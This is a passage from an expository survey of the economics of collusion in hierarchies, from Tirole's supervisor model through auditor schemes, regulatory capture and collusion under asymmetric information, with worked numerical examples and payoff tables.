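| 1. Low, seen | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,010 | 15,010 |
| 2. Low, unseen | 7,760 | 8,660 | 4,820 | 13,480 |
| 3. High, unseen | 10,000 | 10,960 | 4,820 | 15,780 |
| 4. High, seen | 10,000 | 10,380 | 5,400 | 15,780 |

Hiding proof of high productivity now gains the pair nothing, because they receive 15,780 either way. The agent would pay up to 580 for silence, and the supervisor would lose 580 by keeping quiet. The principal has roughly halved this stake by paying the agent more when the supervisor proves that productivity is high, and less when it is high but the supervisor does not see it. To make the lower pay possible, she cuts effort a little further in state 2, so the agent has less to gain by pretending that productivity is low.

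The same pattern appears whenever the supervisor is risk-averse, but not infinitely so. He earns most in state 4, less in state 1, and least when he reports nothing. His pay for an empty report is the same whether profit is high or low, so he has no reason to pay the agent to hold profit down. Effort falls below the efficient level only when productivity is low and the supervisor does not observe it. The principal asks for less effort in that case because the pay for unproven bad projects determines how much an agent with a good project can gain by pretending it is bad, and therefore how much the supervisor's silence is worth to him.

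In the example, the threat of collusion costs the principal about 24 per project, out of the 204 that honest information would be worth. Roughly half of the loss comes from lower effort and half from the higher average pay that compensates the supervisor for risk. The supervisor and agent don't gain what she loses because, as Tirole points out, a rational principal foresees their coalition and leaves both no better off on average than they would be elsewhere.

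### Why the best contract contains no bribes

According to Tirole's equivalence principle, for any contract that leads to collusion, another contract gives everyone the same result without collusion. In this model, the principal therefore never gains by tolerating some bribery instead of paying to prevent it.

Suppose the principal keeps the contract meant for an honest supervisor and expects the agent to pay the supervisor 400 for silence in state 4, which leaves the agent with 10,800 and the supervisor with 5,400. The principal could instead set their pay at these amounts when the supervisor proves that productivity is high. They would then gain nothing by hiding the proof, and the principal would spend the same amount. She can therefore consider only contracts that satisfy the coalition constraints.

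The collusion-proofness principle lets economists find the best contract without analysing every possible bribe. It holds only if the principal foresees the deal exactly and can pay the supervisor and agent directly as cheaply as they can pay each other, so it doesn't predict that real organisations are free of bribery.

The principal must also be able to stick to the contract. After productivity turns out to be low and unseen, everyone could gain by abandoning the contract and restoring full effort. *Collusion and Renegotiation in a Principal-Supervisor-Agent Relationship* shows that if the parties are free to do this, the best contract necessarily leads to collusion for some parameter values, so the equivalence principle no longer holds.

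### The supervisor as owner or advocate

The cost of collusion depends heavily on the supervisor's attitude to risk. If he doesn't mind risk, collusion costs the principal nothing. She can leave the agent's original contract alone and pay the supervisor 5,900 for proof of high productivity and 4,700 in the other three states. The reward of 1,200 matches the stake, and his average pay is still 5,000.

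The principal can get the same result by selling the supervisor the enterprise for a fixed price before anyone knows the state. The supervisor then keeps the profit and pays the agent himself, so hiding evidence would only hurt him. Tirole connects this case with Alchian and Demsetz's idea of a monitor who keeps whatever is left after everyone else is paid. Only the contract between supervisor and agent remains, with no third person for them to deceive. The sale works only if the profit captures everything the principal cares about and the supervisor can bear the losses. Few foremen could afford to buy a factory, just as few police officers could afford Becker and Stigler's entry fee.

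At the other extreme, the supervisor is so averse to risk that he cares only about his lowest possible pay. The principal then does best to pay him the same 5,000 in every state, which rules out rewards. To stop him from taking a bribe to hide proof of high productivity, she has to remove the agent's gain from hiding it. An agent with high productivity therefore receives about 10,760 whether or not the supervisor has proof, which makes the proof useless to her.

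Proof of low productivity remains useful to the principal, because the agent wants it reported and a supervisor on a fixed wage has no reason to hide it. The supervisor in effect becomes the agent's advocate, passing on evidence that helps the agent and withholding the rest. Tirole saw similar behaviour in teachers who defend their class to the head of the school and colonels who cover for their regiment.

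An advocate can still be useful. In the made-up case, the principal loses about 46 of the 204 that honest information would be worth, and keeps more than three quarters of the value. Everything the advocate reports is true, and his silence is also informative, because it means the state is 2, 3 or 4, which raises the chance that productivity is high from one half to two thirds. How useful he is depends on how often he can find proof of low productivity, and if he never could, hiring him would bring her nothing.

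Most supervisors probably fall between the extremes. They volunteer good news about the agent and have to be worth paying for the bad news.

### Short relationships

The model assumes that colluders keep their promises. Tirole's main explanation for why they do so is that they deal with each other repeatedly, which led him to question a common view of long relationships. Economists had argued that long relationships protect investments that are useful only to one partner and give an employer more evidence about how hard someone works. These arguments seemed to imply that firms should always prefer long relationships, so Tirole called it a major puzzle that organisations often choose short ones.

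His answer was that a long relationship also makes side deals easier to enforce. The principal may learn less from a supervisor who has known the agent for years than from one who knows the work less well but owes the agent nothing. He read several familiar practices as responses to this problem:

- Large organisations encourage managers and supervisors to change posts, and sometimes require it.
- France has the *grands corps*, bodies of senior civil servants who move between organisations. Their jobs and pay are secure, so the organisation they are examining has little hold over them.
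- Firms pay outside consultants for information that their own staff could often collect more cheaply. Frederic Scherer made a related proposal in 1964 for an independent board to evaluate American defence programmes, on the ground that people deeply involved in a programme judge it with bias.
- Academic journals hide the names of reviewers, which turns reviewing into a single encounter with the author.

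The supervisor also has a long relationship with the principal, which can discourage collusion. A professor who praises every student too warmly, for example, will lose credibility with other professors. Tirole gave two reasons why this restraint is often weak. The agent usually knows what the supervisor saw and can tell at once whether he has kept his side of the bargain, whereas the principal may need years of reports to judge his loyalty. People higher up a hierarchy also tend to move more often than people lower down, so the supervisor spends more time with the agent than with the principal.

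The same reasoning suggests that the principal and the supervisor will sometimes collude against the agent, who then needs protection. Conscripts leave the army after a short time while their officers stay, and a suspect faces police and courts that deal with each other every week.

Tirole presented these practices as indirect evidence for the theory, but the evidence is weak because other explanations also fit. He acknowledged that organisations may move people to relieve boredom or teach them new skills, although he thought employees would partly seek such moves without special encouragement. The case for rotation also depends on the gain in honesty being larger than what an organisation loses when a supervisor leaves just as he has come to understand the work, and Tirole did not measure that loss.

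### Rules in place of judgement

Tirole also used collusion to explain why organisations rely on impersonal rules. A foreman may know that a worker has a good reason to be absent when his superiors do not. But if he could excuse absences, he could also do so in exchange for money or for workers not causing trouble. The organisation may therefore forbid him to make exceptions. A rule without exceptions is easy to check because superiors do not have to judge anyone's reasons for breaking it.

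The drawback is that the organisation ignores what the foreman knows. Tirole gives the example of an employee who tells a member of the public that the rule clearly ought not to apply in their case, then applies it anyway. This may be sensible if the official would otherwise sell exceptions, even though it looks foolish in each individual case.

Rules can protect agents too. A supervisor with no share in the profits loses little by dismissing a good worker he dislikes. He can also demand favours by threatening dismissal, and Tirole mentions sexual harassment as an example. This may be why organisations make it hard for supervisors to fire people, even when the supervisors know those people's work best.

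Tirole offered a similar explanation for weak financial incentives. Organisations often give a supervisor a fixed amount to divide among his subordinates, or a limited number of promotions, instead of letting him decide how much each one deserves. This prevents him from enriching the whole group at the principal's expense by praising everyone, but he can still collude with some of them by favouring those who do something for him in return. Economists usually explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of risk. Both explanations predict the same contracts, so economists cannot tell which is right by observing the contracts.

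Tirole treated consumers as the real shareholders of public firms, and politicians as their supervisors. Consumers know very little about what a public firm could achieve, so they can hardly tell whether a minister is covering for it. The firm's employees can reward the minister with votes and by not striking. This may help explain why public firms seem harder to control. Tirole called his conclusions tentative and noted that many public firms are monopolies, which are hard to control whoever owns them.

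### How much rests on the assumptions

The model assumes that side contracts are binding, as if a court would enforce them. Cont defends this as a worst case, since colluders gain the most and the principal gets the least when the colluders can rely on each other's promises. If the principal's contract prevents collusion in that case, it should also prevent it among people who trust each other less. The assumption may therefore exaggerate how much the principal loses to collusion.

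In *A Dynamic Model of Collusion*, Acemoglu shows that a supervisor and an agent can collude without a side contract. The supervisor must expect future benefits from keeping his position, and the agent must have some power over those benefits and a credible threat to use it. The threat's credibility depends on how the principal would interpret a dispute between them, which depends on whether she expects them to be colluding, so her suspicions help determine whether they can collude. Acemoglu's argument is also another reason to keep appointments short, because a supervisor who will soon leave has few future benefits to lose.

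The assumption that side payments are made in money is more awkward. The coalition constraints add the two parties' pay together, which makes sense only if whatever one gives up reaches the other at full value. If bribes lose value on the way, the principal is better off than the model implies. Favours such as a quiet workshop can have the opposite effect, because they may benefit the foreman more than they burden the workers. To replace such a favour with official pay, the principal would have to give the foreman more than she could take from the workers. The equivalence principle then no longer holds, and tolerating the favour might be cheaper for her than preventing it.

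The supervisor and agent also have the same information when they bargain. In state 4, both know that productivity is high and what the proof is worth, so nothing prevents a deal. From 1997, economists studied colluders who hide information from each other.

Cont relaxes the related assumption that the supervisor is never wrong. The supervisor may now mistake a productive agent for an unproductive one, or the reverse. When such mistakes are common, the principal does best to pay no reward and treat a report of high productivity as if it were empty, so the agent has no reason to bribe the supervisor. Paying the supervisor to report high productivity is worthwhile only when his accuracy passes a certain threshold.

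It also matters whether the supervisor has hard evidence. In 1986 Tirole wrote that with collusion "soft information becomes useless". Baliga disproved this for a supervisor who either learns the truth or learns nothing. In Cont's model, a supervisor with soft information has no value only when bribes keep their full worth or the supervisor's observations are very unreliable.

Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, studied a supervisor who monitors the agent's effort instead of productivity, and found that collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's evidence is hard. The losses in Tirole's model therefore depend on what the supervisor observes, and don't arise with every supervisor who can hide evidence.

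The model also leaves out threats. In state 1 the supervisor could threaten to hide proof of low productivity unless the agent paid him. Under the collusion-proof contract in the table, carrying out the threat would cost him about 190, so the agent has some reason to doubt it. The advocate on a fixed wage would lose nothing by carrying out such a threat, so he could charge an agent with low productivity up to about 1,470 for telling the truth.

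### Paying the supervisor not to look

In all these versions the supervisor investigates first and bargains afterwards. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) made supervision costly and added an earlier deal to Tirole's model, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor. This kind of collusion leaves less evidence, because an empty report looks the same whether the supervisor searched and found nothing or never searched.

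They found that the principal can ignore the earlier deal if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. The made-up case suggests why. Suppose the supervisor and agent bargain before either knows the productivity, under the collusion-proof contract in the table. If the supervisor doesn't look, the agent loses about 1,340 whenever looking would have produced proof of low productivity, and gains only 580 whenever it would have produced proof of high productivity. Not looking would cost the two of them about 380 per project on average, so the agent has no reason to pay the supervisor not to look. The supervisor alone would lose about 190, so he will look without further encouragement as long as looking costs him less than that.

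If the supervisor and the agent both already know that productivity is high, they can strike a deal before the supervisor looks for proof. He has an even chance of finding it, so not looking would cost him 290 on average and save the agent the same amount. If looking costs him anything, the two gain by agreeing that he won't. With a cost of 50, the principal would have to raise the difference in the supervisor's pay between proof of high productivity and an empty report from 580 to 680. In Bac and Kucuksenel's model, the principal similarly prevents the earlier deal by widening the gap between the supervisor's pay for evidence and his pay for an empty report.

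A gap large enough to keep the supervisor looking may also stop him from hiding what he finds. In the example, the gap of 680 exceeds the agent's stake of 580. In the 2005 working-paper version, Bac and Küçükşenel report that the principal can ignore one form of collusion or the other, depending on the parameters. Açıkgöz (2018), in *Incentive Design in Three Level Hierarchies Under Moral Hazard*, extended the analysis of early deals to a principal who wants high effort from the agent and uses a supervisor to monitor either effort or output.

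## Smaller stakes, second auditors and tolerated collusion, 1991 to 1998

In Tirole's 1986 model, collusion is costly only because the supervisor dislikes risk. In the 1990s, economists studied supervisors whose pay cannot fall below a floor, which makes every reward a net expense. They looked for cheaper ways to keep such supervisors honest, and some concluded that a principal should occasionally tolerate collusion.

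### Congress, the agency and the firm

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; journal version 1991) uses the three-level model to explain regulatory capture. The principal is Congress, the supervisor is a regulatory agency, and the agent is a monopoly. The firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive and chooses how hard to work at cutting costs. Congress sees only the final cost. The agency sometimes finds proof of which technology the firm has, and it can hide this proof but not forge it.

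Firms can reward an agency for silence in many ways, such as offering jobs to its officials, contributing to the campaigns of politicians who have influence over it, or befriending its staff. In 1979, officials sat with company representatives on 820 committees in the American defence sector, most of which met in private.

The agency's income can never fall below what its staff could earn elsewhere, so Congress cannot recover a reward by paying less at other times. If the firm has to spend 1 + *λ* to give the agency a benefit worth 1, the reward that prevents collusion is

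reward = stake / (1 + *λ*)

This is the same reward as in the example of the fine, *k* times the stake, with *k* = 1/(1 + *λ*). The stake is the rent that a low-cost firm earns when Congress has no proof of its costs. Laffont and Tirole found that Congress should shrink this rent by weakening the incentives of a firm that claims high costs, so that it keeps less of what it saves. The supervisor then needs a smaller reward, as in Tirole's earlier model.

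### A worked example of a smaller stake

The following figures are an illustration, in millions. A project costs a base amount minus the firm's effort *e*. The base is either low or high, the two are equally likely, and they are 0.2 apart. Effort costs the firm *e*²/2. The government reimburses the project's cost, adds a fee for the effort, and wants to spend as little as possible. (Laffont and Tirole's Congress maximises social welfare instead, but it also dislikes leaving rents to the firm or the agency, because raising public money is costly.)

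An extra unit of effort saves 1 and costs the firm *e*, so the efficient effort is 1. If the government knew the base, it would ask for that effort and pay a fee of 0.5, leaving the firm no rent.

If the government doesn't know the base, it has to offer a high-cost firm a fee of *e*²/2 for an effort of *e*. A low-cost firm can reach the same final cost with an effort of only *e* − 0.2. By posing as a high-cost firm, it would keep

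*e*²/2 − (*e* − 0.2)²/2 = 0.2*e* − 0.02

The government has to leave the low-cost firm this much so that it doesn't pretend. It can reduce the rent by asking less of the high-cost firm, but effort below 1 wastes (1 − *e*)²/2. Each case arises half the time, so the government minimises

½(0.2*e* − 0.02) + ½(1 − *e*)²/2

The best choice is *e* = 0.8. The rent is then 0.14 and the waste is 0.02, which together cost the government 0.08 per project on average.

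The government might also have a supervisor who learns the base half the time and whose ordinary pay it would have to meet anyway. An honest supervisor would save half of the 0.08, or 0.04. A corruptible one would need a reward of 0.14 for each proof of a low base, assuming that bribes keep their full value. Such proof turns up in a quarter of projects, so the rewards would cost 0.035 on average and reduce the saving to 0.005.

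The government can do better by changing the firm's contract as well. Both the rent and the reward equal 0.2*e* − 0.02. The government pays the rent in the quarter of projects where the base is low and the supervisor has no proof, and the reward in the quarter where the base is low and he has proof. The wasted effort occurs only in the quarter where the base is high and he has no proof. The total is

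¼(0.2*e* − 0.02) + ¼(0.2*e* − 0.02) + ¼(1 − *e*)²/2

The minimum is now at *e* = 0.6, where the rent and the reward are both 0.10. The three terms are 0.025, 0.025 and 0.02, which add up to 0.07, so the supervisor saves the government 0.01.

| Supervisor | High-cost firm's effort without proof | Low-cost firm's rent without proof | Reward for proof of a low base | Saving per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
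| None | 0.8 | 0.14 | none | 0 |
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Corruptible, firm's contract unchanged | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| Corruptible, firm's incentives weakened | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Corruptible, incentives weakened, bribes lose half their value | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.024 |

Weaker incentives double the value of the corruptible supervisor, but he is still worth only a quarter as much as an honest one. The low-cost firm is also worse off because it can bribe him. When there is no proof, it earns 0.10, compared with the 0.14 it would earn if the supervisor were honest.

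A better-informed supervisor makes the firm's incentives weaker still. If he learned the base two thirds of the time, the best effort for a high-cost firm without proof would fall to 0.4 and the reward to 0.06. The government would pay rewards more often, so it would gain more from making them small, and effort would be wasted less often. The supervisor would save 0.02, twice as much as before.

### Interest groups that gain from silence

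Laffont and Tirole also considered groups outside the industry. Suppose the firm pollutes, and people living nearby want it to produce less. When the agency proves that the firm's costs are high, Congress no longer has to worry that a low-cost firm is pretending to have high costs, so it can ask for full effort. The firm then produces more than it would without the proof. The residents therefore want the agency to hide proof of high costs, just as the firm wants it to hide proof of low costs.

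Congress now has to reward the agency for both kinds of proof. It can reduce the residents' stake by having the firm produce less when there is proof of high costs and more when there is no proof, which narrows the gap between the two output levels. Higher output makes cost-cutting more valuable, so a high-cost firm whose costs are unproven gets stronger incentives, which raise the rent of a low-cost firm. Better-organised residents therefore make the firm richer, even though the two groups seem to be opponents.

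Consumers have no such influence in the model, however well they organise. They want high output and low prices, and hiding information leads to the opposite, so they would never pay the agency to keep quiet. A group's power therefore depends on whether it gains from the agency's silence, as well as on how much it would pay.

The result about residents and the firm holds only if Congress cannot do without the firm. If Congress can close a high-cost firm, stronger residents may hurt the industry. Laffont and Tirole also assumed that Congress itself serves the public, which they called an oversimplification, and that the agency's budget alone determines how often it finds proof. The case for weaker incentives seems more robust than the result about residents, because it requires only a regulator who can hide evidence and whose pay cannot fall below a minimum.

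### An auditor who cannot be bought

Checking the supervisor is another way to lower the cost of keeping them honest. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) studies shareholders who use auditors to check a manager with private information. The audits are imperfect, and the auditor and the manager can collude.

Kofman and Lawarrée found that maximum deterrence is undesirable here, even if audits are free, nobody minds risk and there is no limit on punishment. The usual argument for heavy punishment is that it lets a principal check rarely, but it also raises the bribe the manager would offer, and so the cost of keeping the auditor honest.

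For example, suppose a manager can keep 1,000 after a good year by claiming that the year was bad. An auditor's evidence about the year is right 90% of the time, and the manager pays a fine of 1,250 if it contradicts a claim of a bad year. An honest manager will be wrongly fined in 10% of bad years, at an average of 125 per bad year, so he needs an extra 125 in pay whenever he reports one to accept the job. A dishonest manager gains the 1,000 and the extra 125 but pays an average of 1,125 in fines, so he gains nothing by lying.

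With an honest auditor, the arrangement costs the shareholders nothing, because the fines they collect by mistake cover the extra pay. But the shareholders have to pay a corruptible auditor the 1,250 as a reward for producing the evidence, so the fines can no longer cover the extra pay, and each bad year costs them 125 on average. Raising the fine to 5,000 would increase that cost to 500, and the extra deterrence would bring them no benefit.

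The accuracy of the evidence matters a great deal. If it were right only 60% of the time, the fine would have to be 5,000 to deter lying, and mistaken findings would cost 2,000 per bad year. If good and bad years are equally common, it would be cheaper for the shareholders to have no auditor and let the manager keep 1,000 in good years. Kofman and Lawarrée similarly found that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager can be fined heavily.

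*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* distinguishes internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are expensive but never do. It concludes that the best contract may include random external audits. Suppose that when the internal auditor reports nothing wrong, there is a 20% chance that the shareholders send an external auditor to inspect the same evidence. The manager would then pay at most 1,000 for silence, because he would still have a 20% chance of paying the 1,250 fine. If an internal auditor caught hiding evidence loses 2,500, the risk of exposure costs him 500 on average. A bribe of 1,000 is therefore worth only 500 to him, and a reward of 500 is enough to keep him honest.

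The smaller reward saves the shareholders 75 per bad year. They would send the external auditor in 18% of bad years, so the scheme saves money overall if an external audit costs less than about 417. The scheme relies heavily on the external auditor being incorruptible, which Kofman and Lawarrée assumed. Field trials have since tested back-checks on real auditors.

### Two auditors who can both be bought

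Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, showed that two corruptible auditors can police each other. This avoids the seemingly endless need for another auditor to watch the last one.

The principal sends both auditors at the same time, and both find proof that the agent is earning a rent of, say, 1,000. They can hide proof but cannot fabricate it. If only one reports it, the principal rewards him and punishes the other. The agent will not spend more than the rent on bribes, so he can offer each auditor at most 500. If the reward and the punishment are each worth 600, the auditors face the following payoffs, with the first auditor's listed first.

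| | Second auditor tells the truth | Second auditor lies |
|---|---|---|
| First auditor tells the truth | 0, 0 | 600, −100 |
| First auditor lies | −100, 600 | 500, 500 |

Each auditor does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. Both therefore report the rent, and the principal never pays the reward, because neither has exposed the other. Her only expense is the second auditor's wage, whereas a single auditor would need a reward of up to 1,000 for each proof.

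The scheme needs a punishment and a reward that are both larger than each auditor's bribe. Kofman and Lawarrée thought that principals could usually arrange this, since the punishment can be prison or disgrace rather than a fine. They saw the cost of doubling the number of auditors as the main reason such schemes are not more common. Collusion is also more likely if the same people meet repeatedly, or if the auditors can talk to each other before they report. A large government department can prevent such contact more easily than a small office, because it has more auditors to choose from.

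Kofman and Lawarrée found that if the principal always tells the auditors who is first and who is second, or never tells them, she cannot save money by sending the second auditor only occasionally and making the punishment heavier.

Suppose she sends a second auditor in one of every ten cases where the first reports no rent, and offers the second 900 for exposing the first. If each auditor knows whether he is first or second, the second knows that the first has lied and won't stay silent for less than 900. The agent pays, because he has already paid the first bribe and exposure would cost him 1,000. The first auditor can foresee this, so he doesn't fear punishment.

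If neither auditor knows whether he is first or second, the reward is much less effective. When everyone takes bribes, an auditor who finds a rent has only a one in eleven chance of being second. The reward of 900 is then worth about 82 to him, so the agent can buy his silence for 100. A heavier punishment makes no difference, because nobody expects anyone to report the truth.

In Kofman and Lawarrée's solution, the principal tells the second auditor his position only some of the time, and the agent never knows whether she has. An informed second auditor won't accept less than 900. The agent could always offer 900 and keep 100 of his rent. But if only half of the second auditors are informed, he does better to offer 100, which the uninformed ones accept, so he keeps 900 half the time. The informed auditors refuse this offer and expose the first auditor.

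The first auditor now has a 5% chance of exposure, so a punishment worth about 20,000 outweighs even a bribe of 1,000. The principal saves most of the cost of the second auditor by keeping the first auditor and the agent uncertain about what the second auditor knows. In practice, the auditors and the agent would also have to understand a subtle arrangement and believe that the principal was following it.

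### When some supervisors are honest

All these schemes prevent collusion completely. Under Tirole's equivalence principle, tolerating collusion should never cost the principal less than preventing it, but this can fail if supervisors differ in ways that the principal cannot see.

Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, considered a principal who doesn't know whether her auditor is honest. To prevent collusion, she has to reward all auditors for refusing bribes, including those who would have refused anyway. Allowing collusion saves her these rewards, but the dishonest auditors weaken deterrence. Che, Huang and Zhang (2021), in *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy*, summarise the result as showing that allowing collusion costs less when a large share of supervisors are honest.

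Suppose that in the procurement example bribes lose 40% of their value, so that a reward of 60% of the rent prevents them. A government that offers this reward pays it every time a supervisor proves that the base is low. If it offers no reward, honest supervisors report for free, but it loses the whole rent whenever a dishonest one finds proof. Tolerating bribes is therefore cheaper if more than 40% of supervisors are honest. If bribes kept their full value, tolerating them would be cheaper even if only a few supervisors were honest.

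The rule treats the share of honest supervisors as fixed. A job where the employer ignores bribes will probably attract people who want to take them, as Besley and McLaren's capitulation wage did. The savings may then shrink as dishonest supervisors replace honest ones.

Economists have also found other circumstances in which a principal might tolerate collusion:

- Laffont and Tirole noted that if an interest group can pay officials more cheaply than the government can raise taxes, it may be best to let the group's bribes form part of their income. They thought this unlikely in developed economies. For the United States, they put the cost to society of raising a dollar in tax at about $1.30, and they expected secret payments to waste more than that.
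- Khalil and co-authors (2010) studied a supervisor who can extort money by threatening to hide evidence in the agent's favour. According to Che and colleagues, they found that extortion weakens incentives more than bribery does, so the principal may gain by allowing bribery if this leaves less room for extortion.
- Itoh (1993) pointed out that side deals among agents may also help them to cooperate. The principal can gain from this if she captures enough of what they produce together.

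Lambert-Mogiliansky's *On optimality of illegal collusion in contracts* (1998) belongs to the same debate.

### Contracts that the principal will reopen

A principal may also tolerate collusion because she can't commit to a contract that prevents it. In *Collusion and Renegotiation in a Principal-Supervisor-Agent Relationship*, Roland Strausz studied a principal who receives an unreliable sign that collusion has taken place.

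Suppose the city wants a wall that is worth 6,000 to it. Half the builders can build it for 4,000 and the other half for 5,000. The surveyor always learns the builder's cost, but can misreport it only if the builder cooperates. A bribe is worth 80% of its amount to whoever receives it. The city receives a tip-off about bribery after 90% of corrupt reports and 10% of honest ones.

If the city ignores the tip-offs, it has to pay the surveyor 800 for each report of low costs. It gains 1,200 from a wall by a low-cost builder and 1,000 from one by a high-cost builder, or 1,100 on average.

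The city could instead pay 5,000 only if the surveyor reports high costs and no tip-off follows, and offer 4,000 otherwise. A low-cost builder who bribed the surveyor would then have only a 10% chance of the higher price. The stake falls from 1,000 to 100, and a reward of 80 keeps the surveyor honest. False tip-offs lead the city to offer some high-cost builders too little, so it loses a tenth of the walls they would have built, but its average gain still rises to 1,410.

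This contract works only if the city sticks to it after a false tip-off. Once the contract makes the surveyor honest, the city knows that any builder he reports as high-cost really is high-cost. It would then rather raise its offer to 5,000 than go without the wall, and the builder would gladly agree. If everyone expects the city to do this, a tip-off no longer has consequences. The stake returns to 1,000, and the city again needs to offer a reward of 800.

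The city can restore the value of the tip-offs by letting the surveyor take bribes. It pays him nothing, and he reports high costs whoever the builder is. After a tip-off, there is now a 90% chance that the builder has low costs, so the city has good reason to insist on 4,000. Its average gain is 1,400, only 10 less than if it could commit itself, and 300 more than if it prevented bribery by paying rewards.

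The advantage of tolerating bribery depends on how informative the tip-offs are. If they followed 60% of corrupt reports and 40% of honest ones, both policies would bring in 1,100. With weaker tip-offs, the city should prevent bribery. It should also do so if it can bind itself in advance, for example through a law against renegotiating contracts.

Strausz also cites a 1995 result by Scheepens, in which collusion survives because nobody can verify whether the principal is checking for it. If there were no collusion, she would have no reason to keep paying for checks, and without checks collusion would become worthwhile again.

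### Bribes that correct mistakes

More recently, Che and colleagues found a reason to tolerate collusion when supervisors make mistakes. In their model, two agents work on a joint project, and the principal sees only whether it succeeds. It always succeeds if both work, and it may succeed if one shirks. A reliable supervisor sees correctly who worked, while an unreliable one sees one of the four possible combinations of working and shirking at random. Nobody can tell which kind the supervisor is.

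To prevent collusion, the principal pays a wage to each agent whom the supervisor reports as working. She pays the supervisor the same amount for each agent reported as shirking. Nobody can then gain by changing the report, but agents who worked hard lose their wages whenever the supervisor mistakenly reports them as shirking.

The alternative is to pay the supervisor nothing and to pay both agents if the report says that both worked or that neither did. Since each agent expects the other to work, a report that neither worked must be a mistake. If only one agent seems to the supervisor to have shirked, he bribes her to report that both worked, and they share his wage. The bribe lets an agent who worked keep part of a wage he would otherwise lose by mistake, but it also protects an agent who shirked.

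The better policy depends on how often the supervisor is reliable. Suppose, for example, work costs each agent 100, the project succeeds half the time if one agent shirks, and nobody minds risk. An agent who bribes the supervisor keeps half his wage. The principal's total payments for a successful project are then as follows.

| Chance that the supervisor is reliable | Ignoring the supervisor | Preventing collusion | Allowing bribes |
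|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 615 | 427 |
| 30% | 400 | 421 | 376 |
| 40% | 400 | 364 | 356 |
| 60% | 400 | 286 | 320 |

Allowing bribes is cheapest when this chance is between 20% and about 43%. Below that range, reports are so unreliable that the principal should pay for success alone. Above it, the harm from protecting shirkers outweighs the benefit of correcting mistakes. The range shrinks if agents bargain better, because a shirker then keeps more of his wage.

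The principal cannot get the same result by officially paying each person what they would have after the bribe. The supervisor would then earn money by reporting that exactly one agent had shirked. If she saw both agents shirking, she could agree with one of them to blame only the other, and an agent who had worked hard would lose part of his wage. The equivalence principle fails here because a deal between two people can harm a third.

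Allowing bribes has no advantage when there is only one agent, because the principal can no longer identify any report as certainly mistaken. When agents know enough about each other's work to report on it, the principal can do better by checking their reports against the supervisor's. Che and colleagues advise caution even where bribery helps, and would prefer organisations to make their supervisors more accurate.

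## Collusion between parties who keep secrets from each other, 1997 to 2009

From 1997, economists dropped Tirole's assumption that the supervisor and the agent know the same things when they bargain. Colluders who keep secrets from each other can miss profitable deals, and the principal can sometimes take advantage of this.

### When a profitable bribe fails

Suppose an inspector catches people who each face a fine of 1,000. Three in ten would have to pay in full. The other seven could get the fine reduced to 400 on appeal, so they would pay the inspector at most 400 to keep quiet. The inspector can't tell which kind of offender he has caught, and he names a price that the offender can accept or refuse.

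If the employer pays no reward for reports, the inspector does best to ask for a bribe of 400, which every offender accepts. Asking for 1,000 would bring in only 300 on average. If the employer pays him 150 for each report, asking for 1,000 brings in 405 on average, because he also collects the reward for reporting the seven in ten who refuse. He therefore asks for 1,000 and reports most offenders, although he and the offenders he reports would all have been better off with a bribe between 150 and 400. If the inspector had known what each offender would pay, the employer would have needed a reward of 400 to get those reports.

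The inspector has to stick to his price. Once an offender refuses to pay 1,000, the inspector can guess that the offender would pay 400, and he gains by asking again. If offenders expect this, those who face the full fine will also refuse at first. In *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (2003), Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort assume that a supervisor can commit to his offer, and they call this commitment crucial.

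In earlier models, the transaction cost of collusion was an assumed fixed rate, *k*. Laffont (1997) explained in *Collusion et information asymétrique* that secrets between the colluders create a transaction cost without this assumption. Its size depends on the contract the principal offers, so she has some control over it.

### A third party who arranges the deal

Bargaining between people with secrets is hard to analyse because every offer reveals information. A builder who offers 900 for silence reveals that silence is worth at least 900 to him. Laffont and Martimort avoided this difficulty in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (1997) by imagining a third party who designs the side contract for both colluders without knowing either one's secret.

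Their later paper on correlated information, which circulated as Laffont and Martimort (1998), *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, sets out the steps:

1. Two agents each learn something private, such as their own costs.
2. The principal offers a contract that fixes output and payments for every combination of reports. If either agent refuses, nothing happens.
3. The third party proposes a side contract. It specifies what the two will report to the principal and what one will pay the other, depending on what they tell him.
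4. If both accept, they give him their information and he chooses the reports. If either refuses, each agent reports to the principal separately.

The third party wants to maximize the two agents' total gain. He has no money of his own, so whatever one agent receives, the other must pay. He must also give each agent a reason to tell him the truth, and leave neither worse off than if they had refused the deal. The principal faces the same kind of problem. To solve it, the third party may have to give up some of the gains from collusion.

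Laffont and Martimort use the third party, who need not exist, as a stand-in for repeated dealings. Like Tirole's binding side contracts, he represents the worst case for the principal. Laffont and Martimort prove that the principal can restrict herself to contracts under which his best proposal is to change nothing.

They call such contracts only weakly collusion-proof. The guarantee assumes that if one agent refuses the side contract, the other draws no conclusion about the refuser's secret. Their best contract for correlated information also passes a stricter test, in which the other agent may draw such conclusions.

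### Two builders with unrelated costs

Suppose a wall is worth 11,000 to a city and needs two builders. Each builder's cost is equally likely to be 4,000 or 5,000, and the two costs are independent.

If the builders acted separately, the city would do best to build the wall unless both claimed high costs. It would forgo a worthwhile wall in a quarter of cases, but a low-cost builder who exaggerated would risk losing the job, so the city could pay less. It would gain 1,250 on average, compared with 1,000 if it always built and paid each builder 5,000.

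A builder knows only his own cost when he decides what to report, so he cares about his average pay for each report. Many sets of payments produce the same averages, and the city can choose one under which the pair gains nothing by lying together.

| Reports | Pay for each builder | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | 4,650 | 9,300 |
| One low, one high | 4,350 for the low report, 4,950 for the high one | 9,300 |
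| Both high, no wall | 50 | 100 |

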